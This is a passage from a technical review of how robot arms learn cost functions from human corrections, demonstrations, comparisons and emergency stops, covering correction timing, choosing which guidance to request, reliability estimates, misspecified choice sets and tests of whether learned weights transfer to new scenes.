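The same study also suggests that a robot will often be wrong if it treats every moment of a correction as an improvement. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured how many steps it would take to finish the task after a person's action, relative to the best possible action. The average was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations, where 1 is perfect. About 30% of the corrected stretches left the robot further from success than before. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's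 in only 52% to 70% of cases. People steered with a 3D mouse and could not rotate the gripper, so corrections by hand may be better.

### Inferring the goal from the start of a correction

The two other timing studies from 2026 use the 120-person recordings mentioned earlier, in which the arm put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could take hold of the arm at any time. The robot had to infer where the shape should go, so the unknown part of the cost function was the goal's position.

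In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, published in February, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald first trained a neural network to predict when people would step in. Its seven inputs included how directly the arm was heading for the goal, how steadily it moved and how easily an observer could tell where it was going. The network predicted interventions better than a version that used only the path's efficiency. It also used the whole history of the motion, which supports the view that people react to more than the current moment.

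The robot can then use the prediction to infer the person's goal from when they stepped in. For each possible goal on a grid with one-centimetre spacing, it calculates the probability that the person would have stepped in at that moment. If the arm was heading straight for the red hole when someone stopped it, the red hole is an unlikely goal.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald compared three ways of inferring the goal. The first used only the timing. The second used only where the person took hold of the gripper and the direction they started to move it. The third combined the two.

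| Corrections included | Most accurate at the start of the correction |
|---|---|
| Those in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the motion | Timing and position combined |
| All of them | Position alone |

Timing therefore helps the robot work out what the person wants before they have finished showing it. It stops helping when the latest corrections are included, because by then people usually take hold of the gripper close to the goal. Once the robot knew where the person had let go, timing added nothing at any stage, because in this task the release point was almost enough to identify the goal. The release point would be less useful for learning a preference about the path, since the robot could learn little about how far a cup should stay from the laptop from where someone lets go of it.

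### Preferences from before and after the correction

In November, Wang and Fitzgerald used the same recordings to learn a cost for each moment of a motion. Of about 3,600 corrections, they used the 876 from the first 90% of the robot's planned motion. They turned each one into two kinds of comparisons.

The first kind covers the motion after the person steps in. The robot can match the corrected and planned motions at 30 points, as described earlier, or compare only their average costs.

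Before the person steps in, the robot can learn only from its own motion. One hypothesis is that the cost of this motion rises at every time step until it is high enough that the person steps in. Another is that the robot does well at first and then gets worse, so the cost falls to a minimum and then rises. In that case, the robot has to estimate when the minimum occurred.

They tested each kind of comparison on inferring the goal and on predicting how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. The forecasts in the table come from the neural networks, and lower numbers are better throughout.

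| Assumption | Goal divergence, neural network | Goal divergence, weighted sum | Forecast error, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected motion costs less on average | 0.703 | 1.704 | 1.12 |
| Corrected motion costs less at each matched point | 0.073 | 1.574 | 1.18 |
| Cost rises until the person steps in | 0.159 | 2.095 | 0.94 |
| Cost falls, then rises | 0.239 | 2.570 | 1.11 |

With the neural network, matching the motions point by point was much better for inferring the goal than comparing their averages, perhaps because an average can hide a large difference in one part of the motion. With a weighted sum of features, the two methods performed similarly, and neither did well.

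The motion before the correction gave the best forecasts. These forecasts became significantly worse when Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of the learned costs, so they depended on how the cost changed over time as well as on its level. A robot that learned one cost from each side of the correction did well on both tasks, and about as well with people it had not seen in training. It also inferred the goal significantly better than a version of MILE adapted to learn costs.

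Because people gave a full new path, the robot did not have to extrapolate from a waypoint. With a single corrected waypoint, the robot would have to guess most of the 30 matched points, and a poor norm could make many of these comparisons wrong. The comparisons from before the correction would not be affected. Wang and Fitzgerald also did not use the learned costs to control a robot, so we do not yet know whether better scores on these tasks lead to better motions or fewer corrections.

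### Innocent reasons for late and missing corrections

All these methods assume that people step in because of what the robot is doing. But about three quarters of the recorded corrections were too late for Wang and Fitzgerald to use. A robot that took lateness as a sign of tolerance would conclude that most of these people hardly cared where the shape went, although they were instructed to get it into the right hole.

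A person may fail to correct the robot because they were not watching. In the laptop example, the person is 12 times as likely to never step in if the weight is 0 as if it is 3. If there is a 20% chance that they were looking at their phone the whole time, this ratio falls below 4. Silence is then still evidence that the weight is low, but much weaker. A robot that can see whether the person is facing it could ignore the periods when they are not.

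When a person reacts slowly, they are objecting to what the arm did a moment ago, but the robot has already counted that moment as acceptable. Spencer and colleagues therefore label the last 15 time steps before each correction as bad, a stretch longer than the driver's reaction time. If the stretch is too short, the robot learns to accept some of the behaviour the person objected to, and if it is too long, the robot learns to avoid behaviour that was fine.

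A strong preference can look like a weak one when stepping in takes the person more effort. Suppose a person with a laptop weight of 6 has a sore shoulder, so their effort c is 4 instead of 2. They are now most likely to step in at the fourth step rather than the third. A robot that still assumes c = 2 would calculate that a weight of 3 is about 14 times as probable as their true weight of 6. The robot could estimate c for each person, but timing alone may not be enough to separate effort from weight, because a higher effort and a lower weight both delay the correction.

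The effect of trust is harder to predict. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 of the people in these recordings. Half supervised a robot that would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts without help, and half supervised one that would have succeeded in 25%. People corrected the better robot earlier and missed fewer of its mistakes. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the better robot.

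| Measure | Good robot | Poor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Motion remaining at the correction, for ordinary efficient paths | 14.2% | 4.6% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness from correcting the poor robot so often could also explain the missed corrections, but people missed more of them in the first half of the session than in the second. People also believed the robots were learning, when in fact they followed fixed paths and never improved, so some people with the poor robot may have stopped expecting early corrections to make a difference.

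Whatever the reason, people with the same preference stepped in at different times depending on the robot's record. A robot with a poor record should therefore be more cautious about treating a late correction as a sign of tolerance, and one with a good record should allow for people stopping it when nothing was wrong.

It is less clear whether the poor robot or the good one should rely more on silence. The error rates in the table imply that about 26% of the poor robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 1% of the good robot's, partly because the poor robot failed much more often to begin with. This suggests relying more on silence when the robot is good. But the paper reports rates of 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one, and advises the opposite. Those figures are hard to reconcile with its other results.

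The correction itself can help resolve some of these cases. If a person steps in late but then drags the cup far from the laptop, the delay suggests a low weight but the long push suggests a high one. The robot should rely more on the push, because distraction, a slow reaction or a sore shoulder could each explain the delay, while a low weight would not explain the long push.

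## When to ask for a demonstration, a correction or a comparison

So far, the person has decided what kind of guidance to give, but the robot could also ask for a particular kind. The best choice would be the one that teaches it the most for the least effort. One way to measure how much guidance teaches the robot is by how far it shrinks the feasible set, the set of weights that still fit everything the person has done.

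### A few answers or a great many

In July 2026, Larian, Lin and colleagues compared demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and emergency stops in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Their grid world had two kinds of cells, so the cost had two weights. For each type of guidance, they drew random examples from a simulated teacher who never made mistakes, then measured what share of the possible weights still fit that guidance.

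With five pieces of guidance, demonstrations left the smallest feasible set, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited guidance, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

The three paths from the earlier laptop example show why the order changes. Their laptop exposures and lengths are (3, 6), (1, 7) and (0, 10). Suppose the true ratio r of the laptop weight to the length weight is 1, so the paths' costs are 9, 8 and 10. If neither weight can be negative, every ratio corresponds to a direction between 0 and 90 degrees, and we can measure the size of the feasible set by the share of these directions it still contains.

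| Guidance | Ratios that remain | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of (1, 7) | 0.5 to 3 | 50% |
| Comparison, (1, 7) over (3, 6) | 0.5 and above | 70% |
| Comparison, (1, 7) over (0, 10) | 0 to 3 | 80% |
| Comparison, (3, 6) over (0, 10) | 0 to 1.33 | 59% |
| All three comparisons | 0.5 to 1.33 | 30% |

The demonstration narrows the set more than any single comparison because it ranks (1, 7) above both other paths at once. But it doesn't show which of those two the person prefers, and repeating it adds no information because a perfect teacher would show the same path again. A comparison between those two paths lowers the upper limit from 3 to 1.33. An emergency stop gives the least information because it only compares continuing along a path with standing still on it, so it depends only on that path's features.

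### What the ranking leaves out

Larian and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller feasible set than each of the other three channels does. They don't prove the order of those three, which comes from their grid world.

One assumption is that the teacher never makes mistakes, and another is that the robot has at least two possible starting positions. The starting positions matter because a correction replaces a path with a better one from the same start, while a comparison can also rank paths from different starts. If an arm always starts in the same place, unlimited corrections can provide every ranking that comparisons can. In the example, the person could correct a robot that takes the wide path by moving it to (3, 6), which would give the same limit of 1.33.

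The proof also does not account for exact ties. If a person demonstrates two different paths as equally good, those demonstrations determine the ratio exactly, but the comparisons in the proof always have a winner, so they may only narrow the ratio to a range.

The most important assumption for a robot arm is that a correction is a complete improved trajectory, which gives a single inequality on the weights. This ignores errors in extrapolating from a push to a full trajectory, which can remove the true ratio from the feasible set, so real corrections could be worse than the ranking suggests. It also ignores the extra inequalities the robot gets by comparing the person's push with other possible pushes, which could make real corrections better than the ranking suggests.

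It's also unclear how many comparisons a robot would need before they work better than demonstrations. Larian and colleagues tried up to 20 pieces of guidance, and demonstrations left the smallest set every time. Comparisons came close from about 15 onwards, while corrections and stops levelled off at much larger sets.

But these comparisons were random, and a robot can choose better ones. In the table, preferring (1, 7) to (3, 6) and (3, 6) to (0, 10) leaves only 30% of directions, so two well-chosen comparisons rule out more directions than the demonstration does. Random comparisons can be very uninformative. In a second grid world, with lava, the robot learned more from random stops than from random comparisons. The stops mostly came just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

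### Choosing the most informative question

The robot does not know what the person will answer, but it can calculate how probable each answer would be under each set of weights. Jeon and colleagues suggest choosing the channel with the highest expected information gain,

gain = Σ b(w) Σ P(c | w) log₂ [P(c | w) / P(c)].

The first sum is over the possible weights w, and b(w) is the robot's current belief in w. The second sum is over the options c in the channel's choice set, and P(c) is the probability of c averaged over the robot's belief. If the answer does not depend on the weights, the logarithm is zero and the robot learns nothing. The gain is in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when yes and no are equally likely.

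Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to ratios of 0, 1 and 5. It can ask for a demonstration, in which the person chooses one of the three paths, or ask the person to compare any two of them.

| Reliability β | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from the best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0.92 |

Each of the three ratios has a different best path, so a demonstration from a reliable person is almost enough to identify the right ratio. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit of information. But an unreliable person demonstrates almost at random and often shows the middle path, which is about equally probable under all three ratios. The robot then learns more by asking the person to choose between the two extreme paths.

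Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same pattern in grid worlds. Demonstrations were the most informative channel when the simulated person was reliable, but comparisons were more informative when the person was unreliable, even though β was the same for every channel.

Jeon and colleagues note that the rule can also include the person's time. The robot would then choose the channel with the highest value of

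gain − λ × effort,

where λ is the price of effort. Say a demonstration takes 20 seconds, a comparison takes 10, and each second costs 0.01 bits. At β = 1, the demonstration is worth 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 and the comparison 0.66 − 0.10 = 0.56, so the robot should ask for the comparison. At β = 5, it should still ask for the demonstration.

Answering a robot's questions takes mental effort as well as time. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) cites an argument that robots that choose their own questions can tire people by asking difficult questions that keep changing the context. It also describes an earlier method that chooses among corrections, demonstrations, comparisons and binary rewards, but notes that such methods consider one task at a time. A question that is not worth asking for the current task alone may be worth asking if the answer will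 help with many later tasks.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested a robot that could choose between asking for demonstrations and comparisons. It asked questions in four grid worlds, where the cells' colours determined three features. They then measured its regret in four other grid worlds. They repeated this for 50 true cost functions, with ten questions each.

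Demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot had little information about the cost function's weights, but further demonstrations soon added little. Comparisons narrowed down the weights more slowly but eventually more precisely, so they became the better choice later. The robot that used both had lower regret than one that used only demonstrations, and it needed fewer questions than one that used only comparisons.

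In this experiment, the robot estimated how large a feasible set each question would leave, rather than calculating information gain in bits. It used the average over possible answers for demonstrations and the worst answer for comparisons. Judging comparisons by their worst answer puts them at a disadvantage, so the rule does not explain why the robot switched to them. The robot also chose its comparisons, which probably explains why they helped within ten questions, while Larian and colleagues' random comparisons had not caught up after 20.

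But the simulated people made no mistakes, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who demonstrate badly. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a fixed rule of starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons is not enough.

A robot can also choose comparisons that focus on features earlier teaching left unclear. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* does this and tells the person which features to pay attention to. In simulation, choosing questions this way improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, the choice of questions and the explanations each helped significantly, and each made the other more effective.

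### Putting the evidence together

Once the robot has guidance from several channels, it can multiply their probabilities:

P(w | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(c₁ | w) × … × P(cₙ | w).

Each term uses the formula for its own channel, with its own choice set, grounding and β. The order of the guidance doesn't affect the result, provided the pieces are independent given the weights.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm whose cost depends on efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table. A designer first supplies weights that work in two scenes. The robot treats these as evidence about the true weights, but many other weights still fit. An improved trajectory rules out some of them, and a comparison rules out more. All the remaining weights then give trajectories with the right features in those two scenes and in two new ones. The example is constructed, but it shows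 how different kinds of guidance can rule out different mistakes.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey learn from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons without a list of features. They train neural networks to give the person's trajectory a lower cost than the alternatives. For a demonstration, the alternatives are slightly deformed versions of it, and for a comparison, the alternative is the trajectory the person rejected. Corrections work as described earlier. They add the errors from all three channels with equal weight. The robot trains three of these networks separately, and to ask a question, it shows the person two trajectories that the networks rank differently.

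Mehta and Losey tested every combination of demonstrations, corrections and comparisons with 15 simulated people, who taught a robot arm to stay close to a table or away from a laptop. Each robot received six pieces of guidance. The robot given two of each kind had significantly lower regret than those given only one or two kinds. Among the latter, the robots given corrections alone or corrections with demonstrations did best. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, since the robot updated its cost function after each correction but received all its demonstrations at the start.

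They then had 15 people teach a real arm, five on each of three tasks: staying close to a table, staying away from the person, and scooping and pouring with a cup. Their method had lower regret than all three alternatives on the second task, and lower regret than two of them on the others. This is weaker evidence for mixing types of guidance than the simulation gave, because the alternatives also differed from their method in how they learned. The participants did not find the mixed guidance significantly easier to give, or like the variety significantly more.

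Corrections are useful only when the robot's motion is close enough to the intended task to be worth correcting. In the study, people using two of the alternative methods could either correct part of the motion or demonstrate all of it again. After two demonstrations, the robot was still so far from the intended task that they kept demonstrating.

Whether the robot already has the right features also matters. In another experiment, 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. When the robot had all three relevant features, a method that learned their weights did better than Mehta and Losey's networks. When one feature was missing, that method got worse with more comparisons, because it fitted them all using only the other two.

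Metz and colleagues studied more kinds of guidance, but only with simulated people. They used ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which give a value to a group of similar situations) and comparisons of descriptions. They trained a separate network on each kind, usually with 10,000 short segments of behaviour, and used each network to train agents in ten environments, including simulated walkers, a robot arm and driving tasks.

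In tests by Metz and colleagues, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions usually gave the best results, but demonstrations did best for a simulated swimmer. Descriptions also held up best when the researchers added noise, although they acknowledge that real people would find descriptions hard to give.

Combining the kinds of feedback did not reliably help. Metz and colleagues averaged the six networks, and also tried giving less weight to networks that were uncertain. The combination matched the best single kind for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but for another simulated walker it was no better than the average single kind and sometimes worse. Their early tests suggest that a few well-chosen kinds may work better than all six. But they had 10,000 examples of each kind, so adding another kind had less to contribute than it would for a robot that gets six pieces of feedback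 in total.

### Trusting corrections too much

The product formula lets each channel have its own β, but many robots use the same value for all of them. This can be a serious mistake if people are much less reliable in one channel than in another.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to ratios of 1 and 5, and the true ratio is 1. The person twice corrects the path (3, 6), aiming for (1, 7), but the arm is awkward to move and they overshoot to (0, 10) both times. They then carefully demonstrate (1, 7). The robot treats each correction as an improvement and uses β = 1 for the demonstration. The table shows what it learns with two values of β for the corrections.

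| | Corrections with β = 1 | Corrections with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each correction if the ratio is 1 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Probability of each correction if the ratio is 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Final belief that the ratio is 1 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Average ratio under the final belief | 3.85 | 2.67 |
| Path the robot chooses | (0, 10) | (1, 7) |

The demonstration is 5.6 times as probable under the true ratio as under the false one. With β = 1, the two clumsy corrections together are almost 14 times as probable under the false ratio, so they outweigh the demonstration, and the robot takes the wide path, which has a regret of 2. With β = 0.2, the corrections are only 4 times as probable under the false ratio, so the robot chooses the right path.

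Ghosal and colleagues show why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. If the cost of the person's choice is Δ higher than that of the best available choice, the probability of that choice under the true weights is at most exp(−βΔ). When Δ is 1, this limit is 0.37 at β = 1 but only 0.007 at β = 5, so a single mistake can lead the robot to almost rule out the true weights. If the person makes no mistakes, the true weights stay among those that best explain the guidance however low β is, and underestimating β only makes the robot slower to become confident.

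One way to measure β is to give people a known cost function, ask them for guidance that fits it, and choose the β that makes this guidance most probable. In simulation, β values measured this way worked about as well as the true ones. They also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted, which is a different kind of error from random noise, but not when the people were too optimistic.

Seven people then guided a character through a grid world with deliberately slippery controls and answered comparisons. The controls made demonstrations difficult, and measuring β improved learning from them. It made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Measuring β helped most when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons, because a wrong β can lead it to ask for the wrong kind of guidance as well as misinterpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues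 did not test corrections, so it remains an open question how reliable people are when they push a real arm.

### Options the person never had

The robot can also misread guidance when it assumes the wrong choice set, the set of options available to the person. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan classify these errors by whether the person could choose the best option and by how the assumed choice set differs from the real one. They simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava, with 24 cases of each kind of error. The table shows how much regret each kind added compared with using the right choice set.

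| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's assumed set | Average added regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly different | 2.06 |

The last average comes from a few very bad cases, the worst of which added 24.7. In at least half the cases of every kind, the error made no difference or helped.

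The robot's inference can be very wrong when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had. Suppose someone with a stiff shoulder can lead the arm only along paths with scores (2, 9) or (3, 10), and chooses (2, 9). If the robot assumes the options were (2, 9), (1, 7) and (0, 8), the person appears to have chosen the longest path with the most exposure. The robot will infer that they like both length and exposure, which is the opposite of the truth. Including (3, 10) in the assumed set would at least have let the robot account for the person's rejection of a worse path.

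Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the side of a large choice set. This reduces the risk of the worst errors, but the fourth row of the table shows that a large set can still do harm when the best option is out of the person's reach. Comparisons can help in that case because, as Mehta and Losey point out, someone who cannot reach across a table can still compare two trajectories that reach across it.

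### What the choice of channel reveals

When people can choose how to guide the robot, their choice is also evidence about the cost function. Suppose the robot is on the path (3, 6) and the person presses the stop button. If leaving the cup undelivered has a total cost of 12 and the length weight is 1, stopping makes sense only if 3r + 6 is at least 12, so r is at least 2. Now suppose the person could also have pushed the arm onto the path (1, 7). Stopping the robot instead makes sense only if r + 7 is also at least 12, so r is at least 5.

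Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and give the choice between channels its own noisy-choice formula:

P(channel i | w) ∝ exp(−β₀ × average cost of the trajectories the person would produce with channel i).

Here β₀ measures how carefully the person chooses the channel. The robot multiplies this by the probability of the specific guidance they then gave.

In a simulated grid world with lava, a person could correct the robot or switch it off. When every possible correction went through lava, the person usually switched the robot off, and it became more confident that lava was bad. When a good correction was available, the person usually gave one, and the robot learned that reaching the goal mattered enough for the person to leave it on. A robot that learned from the person's choice between correcting it and switching it off had lower regret than one that ignored that choice, and the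 difference grew with β₀.

A robot that learns from a person's choice of channel has to be right that the choice was deliberate. When the simulated person picked channels at random and the robot assumed the choice was deliberate, the robot's regret was high. If the person picked with at least moderate care, the exact value of β₀ mattered much less. Real people may press stop because the button is closer than the arm, because they panicked, or because nobody told them they could push the robot. A robot should therefore use the choice as evidence only if it knows that the person was aware of both options and could easily use either. If the robot asked for a particular kind of guidance, it learns nothing from the channel, because the person did not choose it.

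### Corrections in words

A person could also tell the robot what to change. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, the choice set is everything the person might have said, and each sentence stands for the trajectories that fit it, all equally probable.

Suppose the person can say "keep away from the laptop", which fits (1, 7) and (0, 10), or "take the short way", which fits only (3, 6). With β = 1, they say the first with probability 0.08 if the ratio is 0, 0.50 if it is 1 and almost 1 if it is 5. Like an improvement, the first sentence makes low ratios less plausible but sets no upper limit. Unlike a push, it names the laptop. The person can therefore use words to identify the feature and a push to show roughly how far to go.

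### A procedure for choosing

No study has tested all of these choices together on a real arm, but the evidence supports the following procedure.

1. Check whether the features cover the task. If the robot can't explain the person's guidance with any weights, more guidance of the same kind may make it worse. Have the person teach the missing feature first.
2. Estimate how reliable this person is in each channel, ideally by asking them to produce a motion whose cost the robot already knows. If there is no time for this, use a low β for demonstrations and corrections, especially with a beginner or an arm that is hard to move.
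3. If the robot has no plan worth fixing, ask for one or two demonstrations. If the person cannot lead the arm through the whole task, start with weights from the designer and ask for comparisons instead.
4. When the plan is mostly right but has a visible fault in one place, ask for a correction. Show the person the extrapolated trajectory before learning from it, and if several features changed, ask which one they meant.
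5. When the person sees nothing left to correct but the remaining weights would still produce different motions in other scenes, ask for comparisons between those motions. Choose pairs that differ clearly in the uncertain feature, and name that feature.
6. Stop asking when the remaining weights all lead to nearly the same motion, or when the best question is no longer worth the person's effort.

The person should be able to push or stop the robot at any point, whatever kind of input it has asked for. If they keep correcting the same fault, the robot should go back to the first step, because a missing feature would explain the repeated corrections better than a weight that is still slightly wrong.

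## Testing whether the robot learned the right cost function

Learning the right cost function can mean that the robot now moves as the person wanted in the scene where they taught it, that it will also do so in new scenes, or that its weights match the person's. If the weights match and the planner works, the robot will move correctly in any scene the features can describe. But correct motion in one scene doesn't show that the weights match, because a robot with the wrong weights can move perfectly in one kitchen and fail in another.

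### What each measure can support

| Measure | What it bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of the robot's plan | Motion in the scenes tested | An average can hide a rare but serious failure |
| Regret of the motion carried out | Motion during teaching | The person may have held the arm on course |
| Alignment of the weights | Match with the person's weights | Well-aligned weights can still choose a bad path |
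| Feature differences | Which aspect of the motion is wrong | A large difference may hardly matter to the person |
| Updates in the wrong direction | The learning process | A robot that never learns makes none |
| User ratings | Motion the person has seen | People cannot rate scenes they have not seen |

Losey and colleagues used all of these measures to compare one-at-a-time and all-at-once learning, and the results differed by measure. One-at-a-time learning gave a better final plan when two weights were wrong, but the two rules did not differ significantly overall in the regret of the arm's actual motion. One-at-a-time learning also made fewer updates in the wrong direction, but this is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems because it makes fewer updates of any kind.

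They measured alignment by the dot product, which multiplies each learned weight by the true one and adds the results. This number grows with the length of the learned vector. If the true weights on laptop exposure and path length are (1, 1), learning them exactly gives a score of 2, while learning (5, 1) gives 6. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is at most 1 and doesn't depend on their lengths.

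Even the cosine can rank two robots wrongly. This can happen with the paths from the earlier laptop example, which have laptop exposures and lengths of (3, 6), (1, 7) and (0, 10), when the true ratio is 1.

| Learned ratio | Cosine with the true weights | Path chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.93 | (3, 6) | 1 |
| 2.9 | 0.90 | (1, 7) | 0 |

The robot with the better-aligned weights chooses the worse path, because the ratio of its weights falls just outside the range from 0.5 to 3 in which (1, 7) is best. The cosine also changes with the features' units.

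Regret is the better test of motion, but it also depends on scale, since doubling the true weights doubles it. Scaling the costs, as Zhang and Dragan did, makes regret comparable across scenes. Reporting the worst case also helps. In their grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues measured both the average and the maximum regret over the held-out environments and all the weights that still fitted the guidance.

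Every measure except the ratings depends on a list of features that someone chose. If the tester uses the robot's own list, and that list leaves out distance from people, the regret can be zero even when the arm brushes against someone's sleeve.

### Why good motion does not determine the weights

Testing the robot's motion cannot reveal the scale of the weights, but this ambiguity is harmless. Features that did not vary during teaching create the dangerous ambiguity.

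Suppose the person's true weights on length, laptop exposure and closeness to people are (1, 2, 3), and the robot has learned (1, 2, 0). Nobody was near the table during teaching, but in the test scene someone sits beside the shorter detour.

| Scene | Path | Length | Laptop | Person | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Straight | 6 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Teaching | Detour | 7 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
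| Test | Straight | 6 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Test | Short detour, past the person | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| Test | Long detour | 9 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

In the teaching scene, the robot takes the right path and gets every cost right. In the test scene, it goes past the person, with a regret of 4. A weight of 50 or −50 on closeness to people would have fitted the teaching scene just as well, so more guidance in that scene would not have helped.

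Features that always change together cause the same trouble, such as when a cup stands right beside the laptop. The guidance then determines only the sum of their weights, so the robot cannot distinguish weights of (2, 0) from weights of (0, 2).

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They take the difference in features between every two trajectories possible in one environment. If two trajectories in a second environment have a difference that no combination of the first environment's differences can produce, some wrong weights fit all the guidance possible in the first environment but contradict guidance from the second.

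The proof changes the true weights in a direction that has no effect in the first environment. In the example, this means lowering the weight on closeness to people by ε, which changes neither cost in the teaching scene. In the test scene, the short detour's true cost is 4 higher than the long one's, and lowering the weight reduces this gap by 2ε. The ranking therefore reverses when ε is more than 2.

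A reversed ranking does not always make the robot's motion worse, because both paths might be ones it would never take. But the result holds even with unlimited, error-free guidance, so a robot learning from a few imprecise pushes can only do worse.

Even when every feature varies, the layout can limit what the robot learns. Larian and colleagues sampled 200 small grid worlds with two kinds of cells and worked out which weights fitted all the optimal demonstrations in each. The range of these weights was narrow in some layouts and much wider in others. In one pair of layouts, weights learned in the first worked in both, but weights learned in the second did not.

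They then tested a method that chooses where to teach. It first picks environments that together reveal as many different constraints on the weights as possible, then picks guidance within them. They generated 50 plain grid worlds and 50 with lava, held out 10 of each for testing, and repeated the whole experiment ten times. With every channel, the method had zero regret in the held-out plain worlds and nearly zero in the held-out lava worlds. The same amount of guidance chosen at random left more regret in every case.

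The difference came from which environments and guidance the method chose, not from how many environments it used. With corrections in the lava worlds, it taught in 6.9 environments on average, and random teaching used 7.0. Emergency stops remained the weakest channel. In a map of all 50 lava worlds, they left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three channels left none.

These results assume an ideal teacher who knows the true weights and can therefore work out in advance what each environment would reveal. The held-out worlds also came from the same generator as the training worlds, whereas a real kitchen may contain something that no training scene did.

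### What unlimited data can determine

A cost function's identifiability is how much of it a robot could learn from perfect knowledge of one kind of guidance. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) determined this for several kinds of guidance within a single environment. They let the cost of each step be any number, rather than requiring it to be a weighted sum of a few features.

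| What the robot observes without limit | What it still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change in costs that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by a noisy person | Shaping terms, how an action's average cost divides among its possible outcomes, and the costs of steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping terms with the same value at every start, and the costs of steps nobody can reach |
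| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only the costs of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments everything but the order of the costs and which are zero |

A shaping term adds costs that cancel out along a trajectory, except at its two ends. For example, we could add the change in the gripper's height to the cost of every step. If later costs aren't discounted, these additions sum to the final height minus the initial height. That sum is the same for every trajectory with the same start and end, so choices between such trajectories can't show whether the term was added.

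Noisy comparisons can determine more about the cost function than error-free ones. Someone who never makes mistakes always picks the lower-cost motion, whether the difference is 0.1 or 10. If a noisy person with β = 1 picks it 73 times out of 100, the difference is about 1. This works only if the person's mistakes follow the logistic formula exactly and the robot knows β. It also requires many answers to the same question, and people are unlikely to give them.

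Most of these ambiguities disappear for a robot with a short list of features, because no setting of its weights can produce them. They matter more for neural networks that learn a cost function without such a list.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources with different kinds of ambiguity leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. However, most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities within one environment, so they suggest collecting data in several. They also show that if the cost depends on the outcome of each step, what the robot learned may not constrain the cost at all wherever its actions have different outcomes in a new environment.

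Researchers later studied which environments to use. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite results showing that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. They prove a two-part bound on the regret in a new environment. The first part shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from directions in weight space that no training environment covers, and more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce it.

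In their experiments, a simulated expert gave 100 demonstrations across up to ten training environments. The table gives the worst regret over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. Every pair of environments in the first training set differed strongly, while some pairs in the second set were much more alike than others.

| How the robot learned | All pairs differ strongly | Some more alike |
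|---|---|---|
| Cost, from environments chosen for their information | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cost, from each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Cost, from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying behaviour, from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Robots that learned a cost function from a single environment did worse in new ones than robots that copied the expert. This undercuts the main argument for learning a cost function, which is that it carries over to new environments. The result is partly because the features in this experiment only labelled states and actions, so learning the weight for one gave no information about the others. A feature such as closeness to a laptop should carry over better, but only if it varied during teaching.

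The most informative environment can be one where the task is impossible. Given a set of random mazes, the method of Villin and colleagues often chose ones with every goal walled off. The expert wandered at random in these, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally good.

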